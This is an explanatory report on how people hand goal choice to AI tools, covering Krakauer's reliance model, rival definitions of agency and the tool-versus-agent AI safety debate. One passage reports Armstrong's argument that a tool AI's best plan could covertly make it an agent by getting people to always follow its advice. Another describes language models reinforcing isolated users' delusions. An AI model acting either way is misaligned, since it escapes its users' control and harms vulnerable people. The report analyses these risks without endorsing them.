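# Agency transfer from humans to tools under uncertain goals

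## What it means to hand agency to a tool

Agency transfer occurs when a person lets a tool choose goals and methods. In most tool use, people hand over only labour and still decide what it is for. Agency transfer becomes a concern when a person does not know what to aim for and lets a capable tool decide that too.

Suppose a 26-year-old woman with a biology degree dislikes her job but has no firm idea of what she wants instead. She describes herself to an AI system and asks which career to pursue. It proposes hospital data analysis and writes a plan that specifies which course to take and which employers to write to. She takes the course and writes the letters. She does all the visible work, but the system chose that work and its goal. Now suppose a man uses a calculator to split a restaurant bill five ways. The calculator does all the arithmetic, which is a larger share of the job than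 the AI system did for the woman, but he chose the calculation and knows what he wants the answer for.

Questions like hers are common. In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its AI system Claude and classed about 6% as requests for personal guidance, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Of those requests, 26% were about careers and professional life. The transcripts don't show what people did next, but *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that followed up with participants. Among the 2,302 people in the UK who took part, 64.8% of those who had discussed careers said two to three weeks later that they had followed the advice. This result is self-reported and based on a single conversation, and plenty of career advice is about how to reach a goal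 the person already has.

### The claim in three steps

David Krakauer, who works on complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) that cases like the woman's can turn the relation between person and tool around. He calls this "agentic reversal". In plain words the argument runs:

1. The person does not know which goal is the right one.
2. The choosing then falls to whichever party is better at working out the goal and how to pursue it, provided that party is at least as good at the rest of the task. If that party is the tool, the tool becomes the agent and the person carries out its plan.
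3. The person cannot take the choice back. Doing so would mean internalising the tool's model, that is, building a mental version of its method good enough to work without it, and the model is too large for anyone to learn.

Krakauer's wording is inconsistent on the third step. He writes that the role "cannot be taken back", but a few lines later he calls the change "difficult to reverse", which is a much weaker claim.

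The argument depends on Krakauer's picture of an agent, which treats the person and the tool as the same kind of device, one that takes in inputs, updates an internal state and produces outputs. Each has a memory, which holds information, and a set of operations, which transform it. Each may also have a policy, the rule that selects what to do next and toward which goal. Whoever holds the policy is the agent. This definition is thin, since other accounts of agency require much more. An instrument is a party that carries out steps under a policy it does not set, however hard it works or however intelligent it is. The calculator is the instrument of the man with the bill, and the woman is the instrument of the AI system if she follows its plan exactly.

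A policy covers both the goal and the path to it, and a person can hand over the path while keeping the goal. A driver who follows satellite navigation turn by turn has handed over the route but still chooses the destination. Krakauer compares a language model to a coach when it supplies only memory and operations. When it also supplies the policy, he calls it the "player-agent" and the human "little more than its mechanical aid".

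Goal uncertainty, which Krakauer writes as H(G), is the entropy of a person's beliefs about which goal G is right. Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out those beliefs are. Suppose the woman is considering four careers and thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. Her uncertainty is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions, each cutting the list in half, would identify the right career. With eight equally likely careers, it would be 3 bits. If she comes to put 90% on one of the four and divides the rest evenly among the others, her uncertainty drops to about 0.63 bits, and it falls to zero if she becomes certain.

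The measure assumes that one of the candidate goals is right and that someone could find out which. This assumption fits a search party that doesn't know which of four valleys a missing walker is in, but it fits the choice of a career less well, since a career may be right for someone partly because she chose it.

The other quantity in the argument is hitting time, the expected number of steps until a task reaches its goal. If each attempt at a job has a 10% chance of finishing it, the expected wait is ten attempts; at 95% it is barely more than one. Krakauer uses these two success rates elsewhere in the paper as illustrative figures for a person without and with a tool. In his account, the policy goes to whichever party would make the hitting time shortest. Who should choose therefore depends only on how soon the task would get done, not on whether the person would have liked to do the choosing.

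### Ten years of the idea

Krakauer first drew the distinction in the 2026 title in a 2016 essay for *Nautilus*, *Will A.I. Harm Us?* He borrowed the term "cognitive artifact" from the design researcher Donald Norman, who used it for objects that store, display or process information for their users. Krakauer sorts these objects by what happens when people lose them. Practised abacus users can calculate on an imagined abacus, and people who study a map come to remember it. He calls these complementary artifacts and likens them to teachers. The calculator and satellite navigation are competitive artifacts, which improve performance while people have them, but without them "we are no better than when we started".

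The essay closes with a worry about tools making people's decisions for them, which is separate from this point about skill. Krakauer describes a health tracker that decides what its user orders from a menu, and recommender systems that weaken people's ability "to explore options and exercise judgment". He compares their users to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who ate the lotus and stopped caring about going home. A diner who lets an app choose lunch gives up a decision but has not forgotten how to do anything. The essay uses the word "competitive" for both worries, and other people had to distinguish them.

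John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, analyzed the essay the same month for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He found the distinction useful but loosely drawn, and supplied definitions. A user who has mastered a complementary artifact can do the task at a similar level with a mental equivalent. A user who loses a competitive artifact is no better at the task than before using it, and "possibly worse". Danaher added the possibility of becoming worse, which is largely what the 2026 theory is about.

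Danaher also thought two categories were too few, and suggested a spectrum instead. The point of using an abacus, like training wheels on a child's bicycle, is to stop needing it. But Danaher never outgrows a notepad and pen. He thinks much better with them than without them, and does not feel that they do his thinking for him.

Danaher's larger objection concerned what follows from the distinction. Krakauer's essay implies that a world filling up with competitive artifacts is a bad one, but doesn't explain whether each artifact does harm or only a great many of them together. Danaher assumed the latter. He then objected that tools change which mental tasks there are to do, a point he found in Norman and in the novelist R. Scott Bakker. With a to-do list, remembering becomes a matter of writing the list, keeping it and looking at it. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates fears that writing will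 ruin memory. He was right to some extent, but people found better uses for the effort they saved. Bakker concluded that Krakauer has no way of judging the trade-offs AI will bring. Danaher agreed only in part. He replied that one happy outcome does not guarantee the next, and that if machines come to outdo people at every mental task, people may find no better use for the effort they save.

The argument from history works well against concerns about lost skill but less well against concerns about lost choice, because it depends on somebody still deciding what the saved effort is for.

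*Exbodiment* (2024) returns to the helpful kind of tool in the earlier distinction. Krakauer uses "exbodiment" to mean thought that people place in engineered objects, which then retrain the people who use them. Chopin wrote his Preludes on a poor, locally made piano in a monastery on Majorca, and Krakauer thinks the piano's limits helped him compose the music. Chess players learn on a board until they can play blindfold, and they see more in the board when they return to it. Krakauer draws this exchange between mind and object as a helix. The paper describes the tool as a "computational collaborator" and does not raise the possibility that it might come to control its user.

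*Competitive and Complementary Tools*, dated 22 July 2026, does raise this question, though it is mostly about skill. It is a theoretical preprint by Krakauer alone, with no new data. It models how two quantities affect each other: competence, meaning how well a person performs the task without the tool, and reliance, the probability that the person passes a given step to the tool. A competitive tool is now one that, with use, makes its user more dependent and impairs what the user can do unaided, which is a harsher definition than the 2016 one. The paper also replaces the two categories with a plane, on which a tool's position depends on its transparency, the fraction of its working that a user can mentally reconstruct, and on how heavily the task loads the user's mental capacity. The language model is on the good side for users who reconstruct and check its output, and on the bad side for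 users who simply accept it. The plane provides the spectrum Danaher asked for, but his notepad still doesn't fit naturally on it, because Krakauer continues to judge a tool by what the user can do once it is removed.

Krakauer discusses agency transfer in one short section and a passage in the methods. In his equations for skill, the human holds the policy throughout, so the transfer is an additional argument that does not follow from them. His table of published evidence for the parts of his theory covers skill decay, navigation, abacus training, aviation and labour markets, but not agency transfer. Any support those studies give his account of skill does not extend to his claim about goals.

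### Task, skill and the choice of goals

Delegating a task, losing a skill and losing the choice of goals can each happen without the others. People probably confuse them because all three can happen to the same person in the same year.

An adult who learned arithmetic at school and now does every sum on a phone has delegated a task. Krakauer's own model predicts that this person will still be able to calculate by hand decades later. Psychologists call this kind of delegation cognitive offloading, and whether it weakens any skill depends on how people do it. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which high school students practised a new piece of mathematics. Students with an AI tool that would solve the practice problems outright did better during practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test that everyone took without AI.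 Another group had an AI tutor that probed what they knew without giving away answers, and they did no worse on the test than the students who had practised without AI.

People can also lose skill while their goal stays the same. Cash and colleagues report a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel for growths called adenomas. In the three months before an AI detection tool arrived, they found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the cases where they had to work without the tool. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But even if the tool did reduce their skill, the doctors still knew what they were looking for. Their goal uncertainty was zero throughout, so by Krakauer's first step the tool could not become the agent.

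The woman with the biology degree is the reverse case. She can still do everything she could do before she asked, and has probably learned some statistics, but she gave up the choice of what to use those abilities for. Danaher's *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018) allows for this case by separating the argument about declining abilities from the argument about autonomy, both of which he finds in Krakauer's 2016 essay. The first does not trouble him much. His bank's software now sorts his spending and suggests budgets, so he has stopped keeping track in his head, but he saves more money, which is what he wanted. He takes the argument about autonomy more seriously. The fear is that people become "mere implementers" of suggestions whose reasons they never see.

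He answers that a person who defers to an assistant still controls the decision to defer and can have good reasons for it, and that serious trouble begins only when deferring becomes automatic. This seems right for a single question to an AI system, but it is less reassuring for someone who stays uncertain for years and takes each new question to the same system. It also does not address Krakauer's third step, in which she could be entirely free to stop deferring but have nothing of her own to replace the tool's policy.

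People also don't always act on the goals they accept from a tool. Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, had 470 people reflect on their past year. Some then wrote three personal goals themselves, while a language model wrote the goals for the others from the same reflection. The model's goals were more specific and easier to measure, but people felt that they were less their own. Two weeks later, 46.6% of the people given the model's goals had acted on at least two, against 72.8% of those who had written their own. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a similar result from a randomised trial by Soh and colleagues, in which people who thought through their career goals in conversation with an AI agent ended up less committed to their plans than people who did the same exercises in a journal. A person who takes a goal from a tool and then lets it drop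 is still choosing what she does next, even if not very well, so she has not become the tool's instrument.

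## What makes something the agent and not the tool

Whether a person can become a tool's instrument depends on what makes something an agent, which researchers disagree about. Krakauer counts a machine as the agent as soon as it holds the policy. Some other definitions exclude every existing machine, no matter how much of a person's life it arranges.

### The agent as holder of the policy

Krakauer treats the person, the tool and the environment as the same kind of device, called an open transducer. Each has one rule that gives the probabilities of its next states, given its current state and latest input, and another that turns states into outputs.

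He connects the agent, tool and environment in a loop. The agent sends out a signal that drives the tool and also acts on the environment. The tool acts on the environment too, and the agent reads the result and repeats the loop. The task ends when the environment enters one of the states that count as reaching the goal.

This loop uses memory, operations and policy, which Krakauer calls registers. In long division, memory holds the digits carried so far, and the operations are multiplying and subtracting. The policy covers the order of the steps and the decision to divide these two numbers at all. Someone can write the digits on paper and do the arithmetic on a calculator and still be the agent, because they still decide the policy.

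Krakauer writes the policy as a pair, Π = (Π_path, Π_goal), and defines the agent as whichever of the human and the tool has the policy. This makes agent and tool "interchangeable by construction". He assumes that they can change places, and his argument about uncertain goals is meant to show when they do.

### Rival definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends 75% of the time and slides the opposite way the rest. It therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time if it tries to go right, and 30% if it tries to go left. If an experimenter puts the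 cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A mouse that went right regardless would not count as an agent, even if right was the best choice.

The experimenter has to change how the world works, not just a single outcome. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes where it ends up but doesn't show why it chose to go right. Kenton and colleagues therefore give each variable in their causal models a partner variable that sets how it depends on the others. They identify an agent where changing the rule for the outcome changes the rule for the decision. This excludes objects that are useful only by chance, such as a rock that is the right size to block a pipe but would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

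Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, rely on prediction instead. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer predicts a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their observer compares two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best available action toward it. The observer starts with even odds and updates them by Bayes' rule:

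P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability that the agent descriptions together assign to the observed outputs, and D is the probability that the device descriptions assign to them. If A is nine times as large as D, the system is an agent with probability 0.9.

One test of this used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's next move in this world depends on its last move and what is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices, or about 280 trillion. There are only four candidate goals, one for each balloon. If the triangle takes the shortest path to the red balloon from wherever it starts, saying that it wants the red balloon predicts its path and requires specifying far less than describing the device. The triangle can switch goals and still count as an agent, as long as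 it does so rarely.

Kenton and colleagues object that this method doesn't help when a system makes only one simple choice, since every description of such a system is already short. They also object that it considers only what the system actually does, and so might class the lucky rock as an agent. The second objection matters more for agency transfer, because a person who follows a tool's advice behaves the same as a person who reaches the same decision independently. The two act differently only when the advice is wrong.

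Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is a single right answer. They list four conditions for agency: a system must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking any of these. The physicist Niels Bohr illustrated the choice of boundary with a person wielding a stick, which belongs with the person for some activities and with the surroundings for others. An observer must also choose what counts as having a goal, because even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, can be credited with the goal of setting the room to 20°C. Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a reference frame, and hold that a system has agency only relative to one. They leave open how to choose a frame, though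 they mention predictive power as a possible guide.

Instead of asking whether a system is an agent, yes or no, Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give each system a profile of seven capacities: representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all this without outside control. A robotic vacuum cleaner scores low on this profile but still has some claim to be an agent. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, while the systems work out sub-goals and plans for themselves. They see nothing in the concept of agency that requires this to continue, since people and animals revise their goals as well as their ways of pursuing them.

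Other definitions of an agent are stricter. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari, who told a television interviewer that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (roughly, the ability to regulate one's own conduct) and self-reflexivity (roughly, the ability to examine it), and that machines currently lack all four. Margaryan also rejects calling AI a collaborator, because collaborators must have a similar status and be capable of comparable responsibility.

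The essay asserts that machines lack these features but does not argue the point in detail. The claim looks doubtful for forethought, because Chai and Railton describe AI systems that form, simulate and evaluate plans. A defender could reply that planning is not forethought unless the planner intends something by it, but then the argument depends entirely on intention. Margaryan also says that AI should stay firmly under human control. This is a separate claim, because a person could accept it and still think that machines are already agents.

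*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes agency, in its most basic sense, as a system's capacity to act on its own behalf, which includes regulating its internal states so that it continues to exist. A bacterium does this, but a chess engine does not, because winning or losing makes no difference to whether it keeps running. The paper discusses "genuine agency" in AI as something that might arrive later.

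### Four cases

The table shows who counts as an agent in four cases: a householder sets a thermostat to 20°C, a driver enters an address and follows the satellite navigation, a chess player makes every move that an engine selects, and the woman with the biology degree follows the AI system's career plan to the letter. Orseau and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, but most of the other classifications come from applying the definitions to cases that the people who proposed them did not consider.

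| What makes an agent | Thermostat | Satellite navigation | Player relaying an engine | Person following an AI's life plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the policy | Householder | Driver, who keeps the destination | Engine | AI system |
| Would adapt its policy if its actions had other effects | Householder; the thermostat only together with its designers | Driver; the device in part | Player, if she would refuse a bad move | Person, if she would drop a bad plan; perhaps the AI system |
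| A goal predicts it better than a list of responses | Householder; the thermostat is borderline | Driver and device | Engine; the player looks like a device | Person and AI system |
| Meets four conditions relative to a frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |
| Has intentions, or maintains itself | Householder | Driver | Player | Person |

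Orseau and colleagues treat a thermostat as a borderline case between agent and device because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near 20°C" describe its behavior about equally briefly. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, so they don't count it as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. They apply the same reasoning to AI systems that learn by trial and error and conclude that the training process is an agent, but the trained policy usually isn't once its learning has stopped.

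With satellite navigation, the driver and the device share the policy. Krakauer describes the agent as the party that holds the policy and sets the goal, which favours the driver, but he gives no rule for cases where one party has the path and the other has the goal. On Kenton and colleagues' test, whether the device counts as an agent depends on what changes. If a bridge closes and the device's map shows it, the device will choose another route. If drivers began turning left whenever it told them to turn right, it would keep giving instructions in the same way.

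In Krakauer's view, a chess computer becomes the player when it supplies the policy as well as the memory and operations. This is hard to reconcile with his account of how agency moves, which requires the person to be uncertain about the goal, because chess players know they want to win. Either "goal" must include the aims a player forms during the game, such as attacking the king or heading for an endgame, or the engine has taken over only the path to the goal and the case is no different from the driver's.

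Orseau and colleagues' method classifies the player as a device and the engine as an agent, even without any uncertainty about goals. The player receives the engine's recommended move and outputs a move on the board. "Copy the input" predicts everything she does, so naming a goal for her adds nothing. The engine is like AlphaGo's policy network, which they discuss. A mechanical description of that network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well.

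Kenton and colleagues' test gives the opposite result for most players. If the organisers announced that the loser would take the prize, an ordinary engine would keep playing to win, and the player would soon stop copying it. A player who relayed the moves no matter what would not be an agent with respect to them. Kenton and colleagues allow for this, noting that people can be highly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools in others".

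The woman's case depends on how one states her goal. She asked for work that would suit her, which is a goal she set herself. Stated that way, hospital data analysis is a means to her goal, and the AI system chose only the route, with "work that would suit me" serving as the address. Krakauer does not say at which level the goal has to be hers. Her case still differs in degree from the driver's, because an address picks out one place, whereas "work that would suit me" leaves almost everything open, so whoever chooses the means decides most of what she will live with.

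Orseau and colleagues' method detects whether behaviour is directed at a goal, regardless of where the goal came from. Knowing that she is trying to become a hospital data analyst lets us predict actions that the written plan does not, such as applying elsewhere after a rejection. By this test she is an agent, and the AI system probably is too. But if she returns to the system after every setback and does whatever it recommends, we can predict her behaviour just as well from a list of its instructions, and she starts to resemble the chess player. Krakauer wants to know who chose the goal, because a person can work hard and flexibly toward a goal that someone else gave her.

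Kenton and colleagues' test suits her case better than the others because someone could carry it out. An observer could tell her that hospitals have stopped hiring analysts and see whether she drops the plan. The AI system is harder to classify. Given the same news, it would presumably write a different plan, but an observer could call that a changed policy or the same fixed policy responding to a new input. The answer depends on which variables the observer includes in the model, an example of the frame-dependence that Abel and colleagues describe.

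### Tools that only give advice

An older debate in AI safety distinguished tools, which display options, from agents, which carry them out. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute assumed a highly capable AI would be an agent and neglected the possibility of building it as a tool.

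In Karnofsky's account, an agent and a tool both begin by calculating, from the data they have, which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then takes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the action's likely effects and the alternatives. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore or change by adjusting the settings. It has no goal that tricking the user would serve. Nearly all software can run this way, so Karnofsky expected that very capable AI could too, and thought it would be far safer as a tool than as an agent.

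Karnofsky's distinction and Krakauer's can classify the same system differently. Karnofsky's makes a driverless taxi an agent because it executes the route, even though the passenger chose the destination. It makes a career adviser that only displays text a tool, even if the adviser chose its user's goal. Krakauer's definition suggests that the taxi is a tool and the adviser is an agent.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that displaying plans would keep people in charge. In *Tools want to become agents*, he considers someone who asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. One of those resources is the AI itself, and a capable AI is more useful when it can act, so he argues that for almost any goal, the best plan includes turning the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less openly by arranging for people to consult the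 tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong calls "an indirect way of making it into an agent".

A commenter objected that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop would not create an agent, since an agent would not stop. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" does not limit what the plan contains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the institute Karnofsky was criticising, also treated the plan as the important part. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* he preferred to call such systems "planning Oracles".

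Armstrong's remark about advice holds without the rest of his argument. Even if the tool doesn't scheme, people who habitually do whatever it recommends supply the execution step that Karnofsky left out, and together they and the tool behave much as an agent would. Google Maps remained a tool in Karnofsky's example because the user might dislike the route and pick another. Whether a program is only a tool therefore depends partly on how people use it, and the same program can in effect be an agent for some users but not others.

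In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern expects competition to remove the choice of keeping an AI as a tool. If a human check accounts for half the delay in a trading system, no improvement to the rest of the system can make it more than twice as fast. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Players later left most of the game to the program and contributed by choosing among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes that a program could exploit, some as trivial as a misclick.

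Gwern also argues that a system able to act will learn better, because it can decide which data to gather and how long to work on a problem. An agent can always restrict itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should match any tool and sometimes beat it. This argument concerns performance and doesn't rebut Karnofsky's point about safety. But developers do seem to feel pressure to build agents. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

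The argument is most convincing where results are easy to measure, as in chess and trading. A woman choosing a career has no opponent who punishes her for taking another month to think, and she may not know for years whether the machine's choice was a good one. Competition also tends to remove people from the process altogether, since a player who contributes only errors is soon replaceable by software that makes the moves itself. Agency transfer requires people who stay and do the work. Gwern also gives an example of this, drivers who become "appendages" of their mapping software. They still choose their destinations, but by all following its directions they change the traffic, sometimes for the worse.

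### Person and tool as one system

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a person and a tool can form a single thinking system, rather than the two parties this report has assumed so far. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, so the rotation on the screen is part of working out the answer. The paper proposes that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it also counts as thinking outside it.

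Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs. In their example, Inga hears about a museum exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook he carries. He looks up the address in it and walks to the same place. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga did before she searched her memory.

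If an AI system can be part of a person's mind in this way, then no agency moves when she follows its plan, because the agent that made the choice is her, with the system included. This also changes how to interpret a drop in her unaided performance when she loses the tool. Krakauer counts the drop against the tool, while Clark and Chalmers would expect it, since removing part of her brain would have the same effect.

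The examples don't extend easily to goals. Otto already wants to see the exhibition, and the notebook supplies only the address. Clark and Chalmers list four conditions that make the notebook part of his mind. It is always there, he can consult it directly, he accepts its contents automatically, and he consciously endorsed each entry in the past. A career plan that an AI system has just written does not meet the last condition, because the woman had never endorsed it before she read it. Without that condition the plan might count as hers, but mainly because she accepted it automatically. Danaher thought that serious trouble begins when people defer to an assistant automatically, so the habit that helps make the notebook part of Otto's mind would be the reason for concern with an AI adviser.

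The philosopher Brie Gertler argues that the dispute is about more than words, because the boundary of the mind is also the boundary of the self. If the AI system is inside that boundary, a woman who obeys it is obeying part of herself, and it is hard even to describe what she might have lost.

Solé and colleagues keep the human and the AI distinct and classify their combinations by the AI's cognitive complexity, how much control the human keeps through feedback, and how much the two exchange. In instrumental hybrids, the AI is simple and the human directs it, as with a robotic vacuum cleaner or a classical expert system. Co-operative hybrids pair a person with a complex system, such as a language model used as a collaborator, and last only as long as their goals overlap. In integrated hybrids, the exchange is so close that perception, control and decisions spread across both. Solé and colleagues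 put future brain-computer interfaces in this class, along with people tightly coupled to a language model.

Integrated hybrids can go well if the human can still monitor and correct the combined system. When that control is weak, the result is what Solé and colleagues call a "humanbot". They have in mind a language model that keeps giving positive reinforcement to someone who is isolated, emotionally unsettled or over-attached to it. The exchange then amplifies errors and delusions instead of correcting them. This can happen to intelligent people too if the interaction is not kept stable.

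Solé and colleagues' classification is a conceptual map that places systems relative to one another without measuring them. Its treatment of agency is also uneven, since it describes AI systems in co-operative hybrids as "viable in their own right" but treats genuine agency in AI as hypothetical. The humanbot nevertheless adds a possibility missing from Krakauer's model, in which the policy always belongs to somebody. When a man and a chatbot talk each other into a delusion, the man loses control without the chatbot gaining it in any useful sense.

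The woman and the AI system could fall into either of the closer classes, depending on how she uses it. If she asks for a plan once and revises it as she goes, they are a co-operative hybrid. If she asks every evening what to do next and no longer checks the answers, they are closer to a humanbot, even though the system might show her the same text in both cases.

### Which definitions let agency move

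Krakauer's definition allows agency to move to a tool because it requires only a register that either party can hold. Orseau and colleagues also allow a machine to be the agent and a person the device, but they judge each separately, so a tool can become an agent while its user remains one. Kenton and colleagues require a machine to adapt when the effects of its actions change. A fixed model may fail this test by itself but pass together with the company that trains it, in which case some of the agency has moved to the company. Abel and colleagues allow agency to move in some reference frames but not in others. Chai and Railton would treat the move as a matter of degree, with the machine's agency profile rising as it sets more of its own goals.

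If agency requires self-maintenance or intention, it cannot pass from a person to a present-day machine, whatever the person does. The person could still lose agency, however. Margaryan warns that dependence on AI may diminish it, and endorses the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's point that agency taken from individuals goes to whoever designs and controls the machines. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) also start with people, asking whether they will retain the capacity to shape collective outcomes. They model decisions in terms of the coalitions that make them.

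The choice of goals and methods can therefore pass to a tool even if the tool does not qualify as an agent. Krakauer's definition is enough to track where that choice goes, but it supports few other conclusions. That the AI system holds the policy for the woman's career doesn't imply that it wants anything for her, or that anyone could hold it responsible if she turns out to hate working in hospitals.

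## How reliance on a tool can destroy the skill to do without it

In Krakauer's theory of skill, a person who relies on a tool still chooses her own goals but can lose the skill to do without it. He concludes that two people with the same tool and equal access to it can settle at opposite extremes, one skilled and one dependent, and that a person who has lost a skill does not regain it by using the tool a little less.

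### How competence and reliance affect each other

Krakauer tracks competence, ι, and reliance, x, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They change over time according to two equations:

dι/dt = r(1 − x)(τ − ι) − μxι

dx/dt = βa σ(ι_c − ι)(1 − x) − [α(1 − a) + ε]x

The first equation describes how a person's competence changes. She learns from the steps she does herself, which are a fraction 1 − x of the total, at a rate set by r. Her learning slows as her competence approaches a ceiling τ, the tool's transparency, because she can learn only as much of the tool's method as she can reconstruct. The last term is erosion, which grows with the share of steps she passes to the tool and with the amount of skill she has, at a rate set by μ. Krakauer counts a step as her own if she works through and checks the tool's answer.

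The second equation describes reliance. Availability, a, is how readily she can use the tool. The function σ works almost like a switch, staying close to 0 when her competence is well above a threshold ι_c and close to 1 when it is well below. She therefore turns to the tool when it is available and she is no longer good at the task, and β sets how strongly she does so. The last term describes her giving up the tool, at a rate α to the extent that it is unavailable, plus a small constant rate ε.

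Together the equations form a loop. Passing steps to the tool lowers competence, and low competence makes passing the next step more attractive.

Krakauer chose his parameter values rather than measuring them. The baseline values are r = 1, μ = 1.2, β = 3, α = 1, ε = 0.1 and ι_c = 0.5, with τ = 1 for a fully transparent tool. The steepness of the switch is 12, so σ rises from 0.23 to 0.77 as competence falls from 0.6 to 0.4.

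### Two users of the same tool

Suppose two programmers get the same coding assistant, which has an availability of 0.6 and is fully transparent, although no real assistant is.

At this availability, competence stops changing at three levels: about 0.99, 0.67 and 0.19. According to the equations, people at these levels pass about 1%, 29% and 78% of their steps to the assistant, respectively. The highest and lowest levels are stable, so a person who strays a little from either drifts back. The middle level is unstable, so even a small deviation from it grows.

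The more experienced programmer starts at a competence of 0.8. Like the newcomers in Krakauer's simulations, she begins by passing only 5% of steps to the assistant. She is rarely tempted to use it, so she keeps doing nearly everything herself and her competence rises to 0.99.

The beginner starts with a skill of 0.2 and, again, a reliance of 5%. He improves at first because he does most of the work himself, and his skill reaches about 0.38. That is still below the threshold of 0.5, so the assistant remains tempting throughout and his reliance keeps rising. Once his reliance nears 60%, he loses skill faster than he gains it. He ends up at 0.19, slightly worse than when he began. At that level, what he learns from the 22% of steps he does himself exactly balances what he loses through the other 78%.

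The middle value of 0.67 is a rough dividing line, because the outcome depends on reliance as well as competence. A programmer who starts with a competence of 0.6 and passes only 5% of steps to the assistant still becomes fully competent. But if the beginner later cut his reliance to 5% through self-discipline alone, without changing his access to the assistant, he would improve for a while and then slide back.

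### The two thresholds

Suppose the experienced programmer's employer makes the assistant steadily easier to use. Her competence hardly changes for a long time and is still about 0.9 when availability reaches 0.87. Just above that point, the competent state disappears. Lower competence and higher reliance then reinforce each other until her competence falls to about 0.07. A manager who tested her skill throughout would have had very little warning.

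Lowering availability back to 0.8, or even 0.6, does not undo this, because the dependent state still exists at those levels and she remains in it. At 0.6 her competence would be 0.19, the same as the beginner's. The dependent state disappears only when availability falls below about 0.38, and her competence then climbs back almost to 1. She regains the skill only at a much lower availability than the one at which she lost it, an effect called hysteresis.

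The lower threshold also applies to people who never learned the task. Krakauer finds that a novice who starts using the tool when its availability is above 0.38 becomes dependent on it, while a well-trained person can stay independent at any availability up to 0.87. He infers that schools should teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding agents. If two groups receive the same lessons and the same tool in opposite orders, he expects the group taught first to keep the skill and the other to become dependent.

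In the model, the loss is reversible if the tool disappears entirely, because reliance then fades and practice restores the skill. Krakauer also gives no way to measure availability. Nobody knows, for example, whether an assistant that opens with one keystroke has an availability of 0.5 or 0.95, so an employer could not use the thresholds to set a limit.

### When the tool is opaque

All of these figures assume a fully transparent tool. As transparency falls, so does the ceiling on competence, and below a critical value the competent state no longer exists for anyone, however skilled they were at the start. Krakauer explains that a ceiling below 0.5 keeps people permanently under the threshold at which the tool becomes tempting. With his baseline numbers, the requirement is much stricter than this suggests. At an availability of 0.6, the equations lose their competent state once transparency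 drops below about 0.89. Krakauer estimates the transparency of a map at 0.93, which only just passes, and that of satellite navigation at 0.25. (He argues that a very large model lowers the ceiling further, even if nothing about it is hidden.)

This result follows partly from the model's assumptions. The ceiling limits everything the person knows about the task, including what she learned before she had the tool. When Krakauer simulates an expert who picks up an opaque tool, he lowers her starting competence to the ceiling. The competence of a taxi driver who has known a city for thirty years would therefore fall to 0.25 on the day she bought a satellite navigation device. Without this adjustment, practice would make her worse at navigating, because the practice term turns negative above the ceiling. Krakauer restricts the model to people who always work with tools, so it leaves out anyone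 who learns the streets by walking them.

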